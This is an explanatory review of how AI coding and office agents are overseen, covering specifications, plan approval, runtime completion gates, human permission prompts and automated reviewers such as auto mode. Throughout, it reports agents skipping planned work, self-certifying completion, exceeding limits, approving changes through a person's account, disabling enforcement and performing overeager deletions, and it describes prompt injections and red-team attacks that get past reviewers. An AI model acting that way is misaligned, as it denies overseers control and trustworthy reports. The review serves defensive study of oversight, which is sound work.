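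However, he checked both programs by hand, so the experiment did not test automated checking. He also warns that a compromised model could pass a hidden flaw into every program it writes, without any trace in the specification. Specifications can also be long. He mentions one of about 34,900 words for a similar but larger project, which would take nearly six hours to read at the pace he recommends for reviewers, 1,500 words in 15 minutes.

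Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, also favours specifications but sets out how much the argument still lacks. Intent formalization means automatically translating an informal request into statements that a program can check. Lahiri starts from the first premise, that agents write code faster than people can review it and that errors in code that looks right are hard to spot. This is plausible for a software company, but it depends on volume, and the firm's owner might manage to read all twenty emails that the agent drafts in a day.

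The second premise often fails for small pieces of work. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. A model answers with one line of code that turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], but a user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once would have expected [1, 3, 4]. Stating that wish formally takes two lines, one more than the code. The saving comes with larger programs, where one well-chosen condition on a whole module can replace hundreds of conditions on its parts.

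Automated checking, the third premise, comes in several strengths. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Runtime checks cover every run of the program, but detect an error only when it occurs. Proofs cover all possible inputs, but they need a much fuller specification in a special language. Results so far are uneven:

- Language models wrote conditions on the outputs of functions in large Java projects. These conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection.
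- A system called 3DGen translated the text of internet standards into a specialised language, from which a compiler produced provably correct programs for reading 20 data formats.

Data formats suit this method because their standards already describe them in detail. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained problems, and that it is unclear what a formal condition would mean for some kinds of software. Much office work is even harder to specify formally. For example, no proof can establish that a reply to an angry customer was tactful, although a program can compare an invoice with a payment.

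### Whether the specification says what was meant

Even a perfect check only shows that the work matches the specification, so work that follows a wrong specification will still pass. Lahiri considers this the central bottleneck, since only the user knows what they meant.

He proposes two measures that use a set of tests T, where each test pairs an input i with its correct output o:

- A specification is sound if it accepts every pair (i, o) in T. An unsound specification rejects correct work.
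- Its completeness is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. To measure this, a program replaces o with an altered output o′ and counts how often the specification notices.

Both measures work before anybody has written the code. They exposed a weak specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

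The firm could easily make the same mistake. "Every payment matches a due invoice" is true on a day when the agent pays nothing. The owner also needs the reverse condition, that every due invoice is paid by the end of the day.

These measures help only if the tests are right and the altered outputs resemble mistakes that people or models really make. Somebody who knows the intent still has to supply the correct outputs. A system called TiCoder tries to get this information from the user with few questions:

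1. A model writes several candidate programs for the same request.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output, and the user answers yes, no or undefined.
4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer.

A user who asks TiCoder for code that finds the shared elements of two lists might see [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the answer [2, 2]. Rejecting that answer tells the system that the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Generating enough candidate programs takes a lot of computation for long tasks, and users get no question about a misunderstanding that all the candidates share.

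The firm's agent could use the same idea before its first week of work. It could ask the owner about cases where the instructions allow two readings, instead of asking the owner to approve a page of instructions. For example, it could ask whether to pay an invoice that arrives twice with different numbers, or whether it may tell a customer which employee is on sick leave. The answers would improve the specification more than another general instruction to be careful.

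### Approving a plan before work starts

A plan gives the user another chance to catch a misunderstanding, because it contains the agent's interpretation of the request. Most coding agents now have a plan mode like Claude Code's.

People do not always read these plans carefully. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later inspected the resulting code line by line. Others pointed out that a polished plan can rest on an assumption nobody has checked, such as a network restriction documented only in another team's files.

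Waypoint, the system they built in response, requires the agent to list its assumptions in the plan and mark each one as supported by the code, by an outside source, by a test still to come, or by nothing. The agent must also explain important decisions and name the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with success criteria, and each criterion comes with a command that tests it or a note that a person has to judge it. The developer can comment on any line, reject an assumption, or edit the plan directly. The agent then revises the plan, and work starts only when the developer accepts it.

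In the main study, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further help.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
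| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for implementation | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of implementation | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The row on accepted requests compares different sets of requests, so the difference does not measure the effect of Waypoint alone. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored after ordinary planning concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. An agent can skip this work without leaving a visible fault in the product.

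All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. Approving a plan therefore did not improve the test results, but the tests did not cover the user interface. In one case, the agent stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes, but its implementation still passed every test. Comparing the implementation with the plan revealed the omission.

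Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. They did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan, so the study does not show that better understanding explains their greater willingness. However, with 16 people and three questions per plan, the quiz could have missed a modest difference. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

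Accepting a plan also does not determine who checks the work afterwards. The Waypoint plans contained 210 criteria. The agent itself marked 161 of them complete and attached evidence, such as the output of a command. The other 49 required a person's judgement, and nobody assessed them. In one run the agent used a technique that the accepted plan explicitly ruled out.

### Who declares the work complete

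In most systems, the agent decides when it has finished. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, propose taking that decision away from it. In their system, SpecHarness, the agent can only request completion, and the runtime, meaning the software around the agent, grants or refuses the request. It works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a language model extracts requirements from the request, the workspace and any instruction files, and links each one to the text it came from.
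2. A requirement becomes mandatory only if a deterministic program can check it and has passed a set of trial cases. Vague or subjective requirements remain advice to the agent.
3. The agent plans and works. For some kinds of action, the runtime also checks the requirements beforehand and can block the call.
4. The checking programs inspect the actual result, such as a file's location and contents, and the runtime records whether it passed. The agent cannot write to this record.
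5. If the agent later changes a file, the earlier pass no longer counts, and the program has to check again.
6. When the agent asks to finish, the runtime looks up every mandatory requirement. If one has failed or lacks a current pass, the agent receives the reason and can try to repair the work.

For a task x with mandatory requirements M(x), the condition for completion is:

complete(x) ⇒ for every r in M(x): passed(r) ∧ current(r)

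Li and colleagues tested SpecHarness with seven models on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark where agents use written instructions to produce files and other results. The share of runs that passed the benchmark's own hidden tests rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. The share of runs that failed those tests but were accepted as complete by the system fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. On a second benchmark, about applying guidelines to decisions, the pass rate rose from 86.2% to 91.3%.

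The figures for wrongly accepted runs need some caution. According to the paper, every run without SpecHarness ended in an accepted claim of completion, which would mean 38.9% were wrongly accepted. For one comparison version of the system, which keeps no official record of results, the percentages of passing and wrongly accepted runs add up to more than 100%. The pass rates do not have this problem, but the agents with SpecHarness also received feedback and a chance to make repairs, which may explain as much of the improvement as the change in who signs off. These agents used 53% more tokens (units of text) and took 24% longer, not counting the time needed to extract the requirements.

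SpecHarness still relies on interpretation, which a model performs in the first step, before the agent starts. On a trial set, the chosen model found 77 of 81 requirements that people had marked. A requirement it misses never becomes mandatory, and one it misreads could lead to a strict check of the wrong thing, much like Codex CLI's extra key. Enforcing more of a specification can also make the results worse. Li and colleagues tried letting programs that had not passed their trials block completion. With the strongest model, this reduced wrongly accepted runs from 6.9% to 5.7%, but it also lowered the pass rate from 85.1% to 79.3%.

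Practitioners are starting to write the decision about completion into the specification. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes loop specifications, which tell an agent when to start, what to achieve, how to verify the result, when to stop and what to remember between runs. Of the 50 published examples Macedo classified, 35 relied mainly on a deterministic test or a fixed rule for verification, 11 on another model's judgement, and only one on a person's approval. The examples describe how the loops should work and don't record what happened when they ran. A deterministic test also loses much of its value if the agent runs it and decides what to do about a failure.

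Abdo and Brom examined a workflow with this weakness. It takes Claude Code through a series of documents, from an initial decision to a list of tasks, and the user must approve each document before the next stage. A separate instance of the model then carries out each task and may change only the files listed in it. After each block of tasks, the main agent (the orchestrator) compares an inventory of the project's files with an earlier one. If it finds a change that no task declared, it must stop. Apart from one restriction on the reviewing model's tools, almost every control in this workflow is an instruction to the model it constrains.

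The two researchers analysed the records of nine features in seven of their own projects, whose products included software, books and the paper itself. The instances carrying out the tasks kept to their files, with only one undeclared change in the project folder. The orchestrator was less reliable. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four of those cases. Most of the changes came from harmless sources, either requests the researchers had made during the work or other software on the computer, but the rule did not allow the orchestrator to treat harmless changes differently. The count of 11 is incomplete because the orchestrator recorded some other undeclared changes as clean or took a new inventory that included them.

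Stopping when two lists of files don't match requires no intelligence, so ordinary code could do it every time. In a study of scientific software by Dhruv and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom cite, agents exceeded a limit on repetitions when it was written only in the prompt, in one case reaching 67 rounds with a limit of 30, but stayed within the limit when code enforced it.

An agent can also end up giving the approval. Abdo and Brom mention a financial start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes made after this rule took effect, 71 were approved only by an agent, through the technical lead's account.

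The firm can avoid both problems with a short script that runs where the agent cannot edit it. Every evening, the script could compare the bank's list of payments with the due invoices and report any difference to the owner. The agent should not be able to add an invoice to the approved list or answer in the owner's name. This check would detect a missing payment, which a gate on payments cannot do, but it would detect a wrong payment only after the money had left.

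## Per-action human review and what it catches

A person who approves each payment can stop a wrong one before the money leaves, and can use knowledge that isn't in the firm's files. Suppose the firm's agent proposes to pay the landlord €1,300. The invoice is genuine, the account number matches the supplier records, and the day's total stays under the cap. But the landlord told the owner on the phone yesterday that he would waive this month's rent because of a broken boiler. The owner therefore knows the payment is wrong, even though all the firm's written rules and instructions would allow it.

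A human reviewer can also recognise a harm that nobody thought to write a rule against, such as sending a friendly, accurate reply to a customer whose lawyer has just threatened to sue, and can be held accountable for the decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override or reverse their output.

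*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems had some form of human approval while the agent was running. This approval protects the firm only if the reviewer reads the prompt, understands what the action would do, has time to decide, and sees the action that will actually run.

### Attention over a session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt could not cause damage.

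Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so part of the fall may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt rather than how tired they were. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

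The testers had no project to protect, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be on a personal laptop. But people tend to take more care when somebody is evaluating them, and real dangers are often less obvious than these commands, both of which would make the study's catch rate too high. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch in daily work. The testers also had no private knowledge like the owner's phone call, so the study left out the main advantage of a human reviewer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments in the field have the same weakness because they use artificial checking tasks.

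People did much better in a shorter test with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. One group approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved about 40% of those. The prompts described each action in plain language, and 18 are too few to wear most people out. Participants had also just practised judging spending, sending, deleting and access to private data, which may have made them more alert.

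### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier put the figure at roughly 93%. This alone does not prove that they are careless. If q is the share of harmful calls, b the reviewer's miss rate and f the false-block rate, then:

approval rate = qb + (1 − q)(1 − f)

Suppose one call in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful call but wrongly refuses 2.9% of the others approves 97.0% of prompts, and so does one who catches no harmful calls and wrongly refuses 3.0% of the others. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. We therefore can't tell from the approval rate alone which of the first two reviewers catches harmful calls. The tester study avoids this problem because Anthropic knew which command the testers should have refused.

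The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they evidently push back when a question seems worth their time. But a user may reject a plan because of a design choice that has nothing to do with safety, which makes the difference in rejection rates only suggestive evidence of how much attention users pay.

The rules that users write are better evidence that many would rather not review commands at all. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write its own Python programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Per-action review can't catch problems in calls that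 run without a prompt, however carefully the user checks the others.

Skipped prompts also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Because the collection contains only reports of damage, it cannot show how often prompts prevented damage.

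Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than growing trust.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A careful reader can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

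The team gave four kinds of prompt to 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every participant decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
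| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version quotes the user's restriction and states in one place that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, without giving a verdict. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about four points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in each group, whether they saw the organised version or the plain log.

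Half the requests these participants saw were harmful, so they had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably do worse. Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times, 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and about 55 minutes with the organised version.

A firm that wants more detailed prompts therefore has to reduce their number. Running the agent in a sandbox helps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), sandboxed Codex and Claude Code ask only about operations that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also state whether the user could undo the action. A draft reply and a bank transfer would then look different to the firm's owner, even if the agent described both as routine.

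The organised prompt depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). A reviewer would have received no useful warning about the other 13.

### The action approved and the action that runs

In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary that the user approves. If an attacker has taken over the agent, that summary can describe a harmful command as a routine one. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, uses the term "consent integrity" for the property that such prompts lack. It has four conditions:

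- Trusted software outside the agent describes the action by examining the action itself, not the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data would go or whether a deletion is permanent.
- The person reads the description and answers through a channel that the agent can neither alter nor answer.
- The consent covers that exact action and no other.

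Banks and digital signatures rely on the same idea. A hardware wallet, for example, displays the details of a transaction on its own screen because an attacker may control the computer. A shell command is harder to display accurately than a transaction because no program can work out the effects of every command. Weng therefore weakens the second condition. The software labels anything it cannot interpret "uninspectable", so the person at least knows that nobody has checked it.

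Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90.0% and silently passed the rest, always because the command used a program on its trusted list. He then ran it on 28,798 examples of normal use. It would have asked the user about 95.9% of them and labelled 87.0% uninspectable. Shortening the trusted list would catch more misuse but produce more prompts. Weng assumes the protected channel and the interception of every action, but the prototype included neither. He also leaves open whether people would understand an accurate description.

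The firm's task is easier because its payment tool takes only a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness can display those three values directly, alongside the account number from the supplier records.

An accurate description can still go out of date. A user might approve a message to the "staff" mailing list, and a colleague might then add an outside consultant to the list before the message is sent. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". Its tests used 1,377 tool calls proposed by language models in simulated settings where the underlying data could change. When approval covered a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8% of the proposals led to unsafe effects broader than what the user had approved. The paper's own system rehearses the action, shows the user the resulting effects for approval, and checks them again just before execution. It allowed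 no such cases. The 7.8% depends on how the researchers built the settings, so it does not predict how often this happens in practice.

EffectMatch, which compares an action's lasting changes with the approved ones, also guards against stale consent by making each approval valid for one execution in one recorded state. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a company approves an invoice and then puts the supplier on a blocklist. The approval no longer works, even though the invoice has not changed.

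### Approvals through a person's account

An approval is also of little use as evidence if nobody can tell who decided. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied this problem at his own company, Bashi AI, the financial start-up where an agent submitted the only valid approval for 71 of 263 changes. The company required approval from someone other than the change's author and was preparing for a security audit. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions through his own account on GitHub, the service that stores the code. One session reviewed his colleagues' changes, checked that the automated tests had passed, and submitted approvals that GitHub recorded as ordinary approvals by him.

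Manji made some of the 71 decisions himself and a session passed them on, while he left others to the session. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who made each one. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

The other 192 changes had approvals from two engineers' accounts, but these do not prove that the engineers read the changes closely either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, and the engineer then checked their findings and made the decision. Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real financial data or boundary values. One found a test that failed in three of five local runs although the official run had passed. Two people's answers cannot measure how much review catches, but they are consistent with the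 case for a reviewer who knows something that the agent's own checks do not cover.

An approval gate also reduces a person's judgement to a yes or a no. One engineer approved two changes on the written condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as plain approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

Manji's sessions could even change the approval rule, because his account administered it. In the weeks before the rule took lasting effect on 3 October 2026, sessions switched enforcement off, merged changes and switched it back on several times, sometimes under a recorded emergency procedure. Manji now recommends separate accounts for agents, a rule that counts only people's approvals, and no agent access to the rule's settings. A record of who decided is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel no agent can use.

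This rules out approval by email for the firm. The agent works in the office mailbox, so it could read the approval request and might be able to reply to it. A confirmation in the banking app on the owner's phone avoids this problem, as long as the agent has no access to the phone or the app's credentials.

### Whether approving wears down the approver

In 1983, long before LLM agents, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Research on computer warnings is somewhat more hopeful. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt as evidence that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, so developers can do something about inattention.

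Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe three ways in which this happens:

- Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention.
- Users do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill needed to judge it. Beginners may never acquire that skill.
- Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. A tired user's quick approval then rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next review harder.

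The tester study supports the claim about attention. The claim about skill concerns months or years of use, so a single session can't test it. Much of the support for it comes from developers' own accounts and from other uses of AI, including an early study of people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

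They also answer two objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan in progress. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but note that a tired person reads them no more carefully than anything else and that explanations can increase unjustified trust.

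Experiments on displays give some support to both sides of that second argument. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. But in Hossain and colleagues' study, people given fuller prompts made better decisions and had a more accurate sense of when they were right. A display can help, but its developer has to test whether it improves decisions or only confidence.

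The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose change both the software and the reviewer's job:

- **Friction:** the user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or has to state what assumption the approval rests on.
- **Fewer decisions:** the agent completes a batch of related work for review, and code first checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Measurement:** the software looks for falling review times at a constant approval rate, or plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.
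- **Practice:** reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Roles:** the reviewer has the necessary expertise and does not benefit from approving.

Planted errors are the most informative of these measures because they show how often reviewers miss errors, which an approval rate does not. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge employees. The researchers have not tested the remedies together on agents.

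A small firm whose owner is the only reviewer can't rotate reviewers, but it can use some of the other measures. The owner could list the invoices due this week before opening the agent's proposals. Once a month, the bookkeeper could add a false invoice to the batch, with payment disabled, and record whether the owner approves it.

### Watching and interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving each step and intervene only when something looks wrong. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), and Anthropic reports that experienced users do so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to Anthropic figures reproduced in The Greek Courier's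 *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing. That fairly describes how people work, but the figures do not measure how much harm those people prevent. Users also interrupt to correct a misunderstanding or add a detail, and someone who has stopped approving steps has more reason to interrupt.

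If the reviewer is absent, a tool call that needs approval waits, but an agent that runs until someone interrupts it carries on. Even an attentive observer may be too late to stop an email, which leaves within seconds. Interruption works best against gradual harm, such as the deletion of a large mailbox, and only if the stop command works. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting messages and still had to run to the computer to stop it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for irreversible or ambiguous steps, and pausing or taking over when the situation could change faster than the user can respond.

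People watching an agent also have to notice trouble without a prompt, and they seldom do. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to its content. The participants were trying to finish a task, as most users of agents are, and nobody had asked them to look for attacks. A dedicated observer might notice more.

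Few studies compare the two methods directly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. In that study, the oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. A firm may therefore gain more by reducing the number of problematic actions its agents propose than by changing how its staff watch for them.

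Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the user's work and took little effort to check. The firm could apply this to outgoing mail, which it already holds for half an hour. An alert on the owner's phone could name any new outside recipient, show the attachment and include a cancel button. Without an alert, the delay helps only if the owner happens to look. The owner should keep approving each payment above €500, because a missed alert would let the payment go through and the bank may be unable to recover the money.

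## Automated reviewers in place of the person

A model can answer permission prompts without getting tired. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's reviewer kept catching most of the dangerous commands no matter how long a session lasted. Automated reviewers have much more trouble with actions that are harmful only because the user did not permit them. A payment or an email is often harmful for that reason.

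### From a proposed call to a verdict

Anthropic published the design of auto mode on 25 March 2026 and has since changed parts of it. A proposed call now goes through up to five steps:

1. Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. Auto mode suspends any allow rule that would let the agent run arbitrary programs, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the review.
2. Code allows actions that only read, as well as edits to most files in the project folder. Anthropic's reason is that developers can inspect such edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
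3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, a separate model. In a fast stage, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast stage blocks the call, the reviewer goes over the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. If the reasoning stage also blocks the call, it does not run. The agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue, not a way around the block.

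For the firm's agent, the same scheme would let mail searches, supplier lookups and drafts through without review, and would send every outgoing message and payment to the reviewer.

After the reviewer blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the next call, auto mode resumes. In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run at this point because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked call does not run and the agent keeps working. An agent left alone overnight could propose one variation of a blocked call after another, each with its own chance of getting past the reviewer.

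An agent can also delegate work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so everything it does could look like something a user had requested. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, each action it takes, and its report at the end. If that final review finds a problem, the first agent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

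### What the reviewer reads

In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own text so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removed tool results because they are the main route for prompt injections. If a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer receives the upload call without the file and can still detect that the user did not ask for the upload.

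Anthropic also tried adding the agent's text and the tool results to what the reviewer saw, which made it worse at catching overreach. Of the versions tested, the one that saw only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain an injection.

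The reviewer can no longer see where the values in a call came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular job number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. The firm would have the same problem if the owner asked the agent to pay this morning's invoice. The reviewer would see an amount and an account number but neither the invoice nor the supplier records, so it could not tell a payment to a fraudster's account from the right one.

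Outgoing mail suits this design better, because the full text of a message is part of the call. The reviewer could notice an employee's salary in a message to a supplier, even if no folder or label had marked it as private. The firm's environment controls and policy rules could not detect this.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context without showing it tool results. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and gives the reviewer the result. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public. The firm could likewise give its reviewer the supplier's recorded account number, as in the owner's approval prompt.

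Even a reviewer that sees the whole call may be unable to predict its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular program. Auto mode allowed the requested command, but the program also replaced a source file with a comment. In a second case, a database command deleted three tables as a side effect. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives its reviewer a short report of the effects. With these reports, the reviewer blocked both commands.

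### Remarks mistaken for consent

Anthropic's March figures show how much the two stages differ:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the calls that the fast stage flagged for blocking, so it can release calls but can't catch any that the fast stage missed. It therefore reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses, a tradeoff that any gate faces when it has no new information. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because auto mode is meant to let the agent work without interruptions.

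The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach and also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The firm's owner could run into the same error by writing "please sort things out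 with the printing company today", which a reviewer might read as consent to pay a disputed invoice.

Under the current rules in Anthropic's documentation, the user's consent must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says otherwise. Anthropic tells the reviewer never to approve data leaks, even at the user's request. But a model still applies all these rules, and it has to decide whether a given upload is a leak.

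### Apollo's attacks and the flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic received some of the successful attacks and strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it the extra context about the project and its destinations. Apollo then repeated the test, including attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

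Anthropic had worked from some of those attacks, so the result on the unseen ones is more informative. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% does not predict how often the reviewer misses harm in ordinary use.

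Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database. Among those in auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

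These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode the worse of the two. Anthropic does not give the share flagged in each mode. Users also chose their mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves. Manual approval did let serious harm through, but the comparison cannot establish that switching to auto mode would have prevented it.

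### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI added a similar reviewer to Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it, such as connecting to a blocked website. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
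- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

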